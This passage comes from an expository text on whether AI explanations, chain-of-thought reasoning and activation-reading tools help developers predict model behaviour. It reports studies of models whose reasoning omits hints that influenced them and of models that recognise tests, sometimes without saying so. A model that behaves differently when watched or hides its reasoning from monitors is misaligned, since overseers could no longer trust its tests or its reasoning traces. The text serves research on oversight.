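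These results are encouraging, but the second question was always very similar to the first. They show that explanations help with small changes to a familiar kind of question, and provide little evidence about how well explanations would help with a new kind of task.

The predictors were also language models, and people seem to benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct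 prediction. As in the Ms. Pac-Man study, people's confidence did not reliably indicate whether an explanation had helped them.

In the same study, explanations improved the accuracy of two language models by about 15 and 30 percentage points on average, with the larger gain for the weaker model. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A high score with automated predictors therefore doesn't show that a human developer would benefit. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanation. A model could do this by answering the second question itself and assuming that the other model would give the same answer. Mayne and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the predictors' accuracy without the explanation.

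An agent's actions are rarely a plain yes or no. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model explaining that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can then predict that the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but not how the summary will be worded. A developer testing explanations of an agent therefore has to choose which properties of the agent's behaviour to predict, such as whether it will delete a file or ask for permission first.

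### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems more promising than an explanation written afterwards, because the model produces it on the way to the answer. Researchers often test it by planting a hint in the prompt.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer.
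2. Ask the same question without the hint.
3. If the answer changes, conclude that the hint mattered.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

If a model uses a hint without mentioning it, someone who reads its reasoning will wrongly expect the same answer when the hint is gone. Anthropic's 2025 paper on this problem states its conclusion in its title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (2026), a follow-up, describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models. That comparison used only hints that played on the model's tendency to agree with the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the chain of thought and the final answer can diverge. A developer who reads only the text meant for users may therefore miss something the model wrote in its reasoning.

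Models also give unfaithful explanations without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on standard questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as giving the same answer to two questions whose answers should differ and justifying it differently each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely. Methods that work on hints may also fail elsewhere. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one method of training models to report what influenced them gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

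Written reasoning may become less useful for predicting an agent's behavior as models improve, because more of the reasoning may happen outside the text. Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

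### Translating activations into words

What a model doesn't write down may still be visible in its activations. Researchers studied coins and cheese in game agents by finding features and naming them. The corresponding tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of active features, each with a short description. A newer tool gives a whole description at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of the model to turn an activation h into text and another to turn the text back into an activation, so that

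reconstruct(describe(h)) ≈ h

A description scores well if it contains enough information to recover the activation. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but they were still readable and became more informative as training went on. An auditing agent was better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when it had this tool than when it didn't.

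Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether such tools help an agent predict a target model's behaviour. The agent read a transcript and a claim that an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. The agent could also query a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies.

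The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. Saliency maps have the same weakness. The tools may do better in audits because the flaws there come from narrow extra training, which could make them easier to detect than naturally occurring behaviour.

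Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt, as they do in their own investigations. A tool that reads activations would be most valuable for suggesting edits nobody had thought of, and their test didn't measure that.

The teams that build these tools have lowered their ambitions. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar shift, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

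### Agents that can recognise a test

Unlike a game agent, which has no concept of a test, a language model may detect that a scenario looks artificial. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, and treats the tendency to act on that distinction, which is harder to measure, as separate.

If a language model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results describe only its behaviour in tests. If it always recognises tests and behaves differently in them, testing never samples the conditions it meets after release, so no number of test episodes without failures can put an upper limit on its failure rate there. Experiments that edit the model's prompts, and studies of how well explanations predict its behaviour, have the same limitation if the model can tell that they are experiments.

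Current models can distinguish tests from real use, at least to some extent. *EvalDetectBench* describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which frontier models scored up to 0.83 at this task, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe could separate test prompts from real-use prompts using the activations of each of the six models it examined, with scores above 0.7. The probe may partly be detecting superficial differences between the prompts, and a model that represents the difference between tests and real use does not necessarily act on it.

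A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading the chain of thought isn't enough to rule the problem out. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and checked these cases with independent methods. A developer who finds such a case can make the scenario more realistic and run it again to see whether the behaviour changes.
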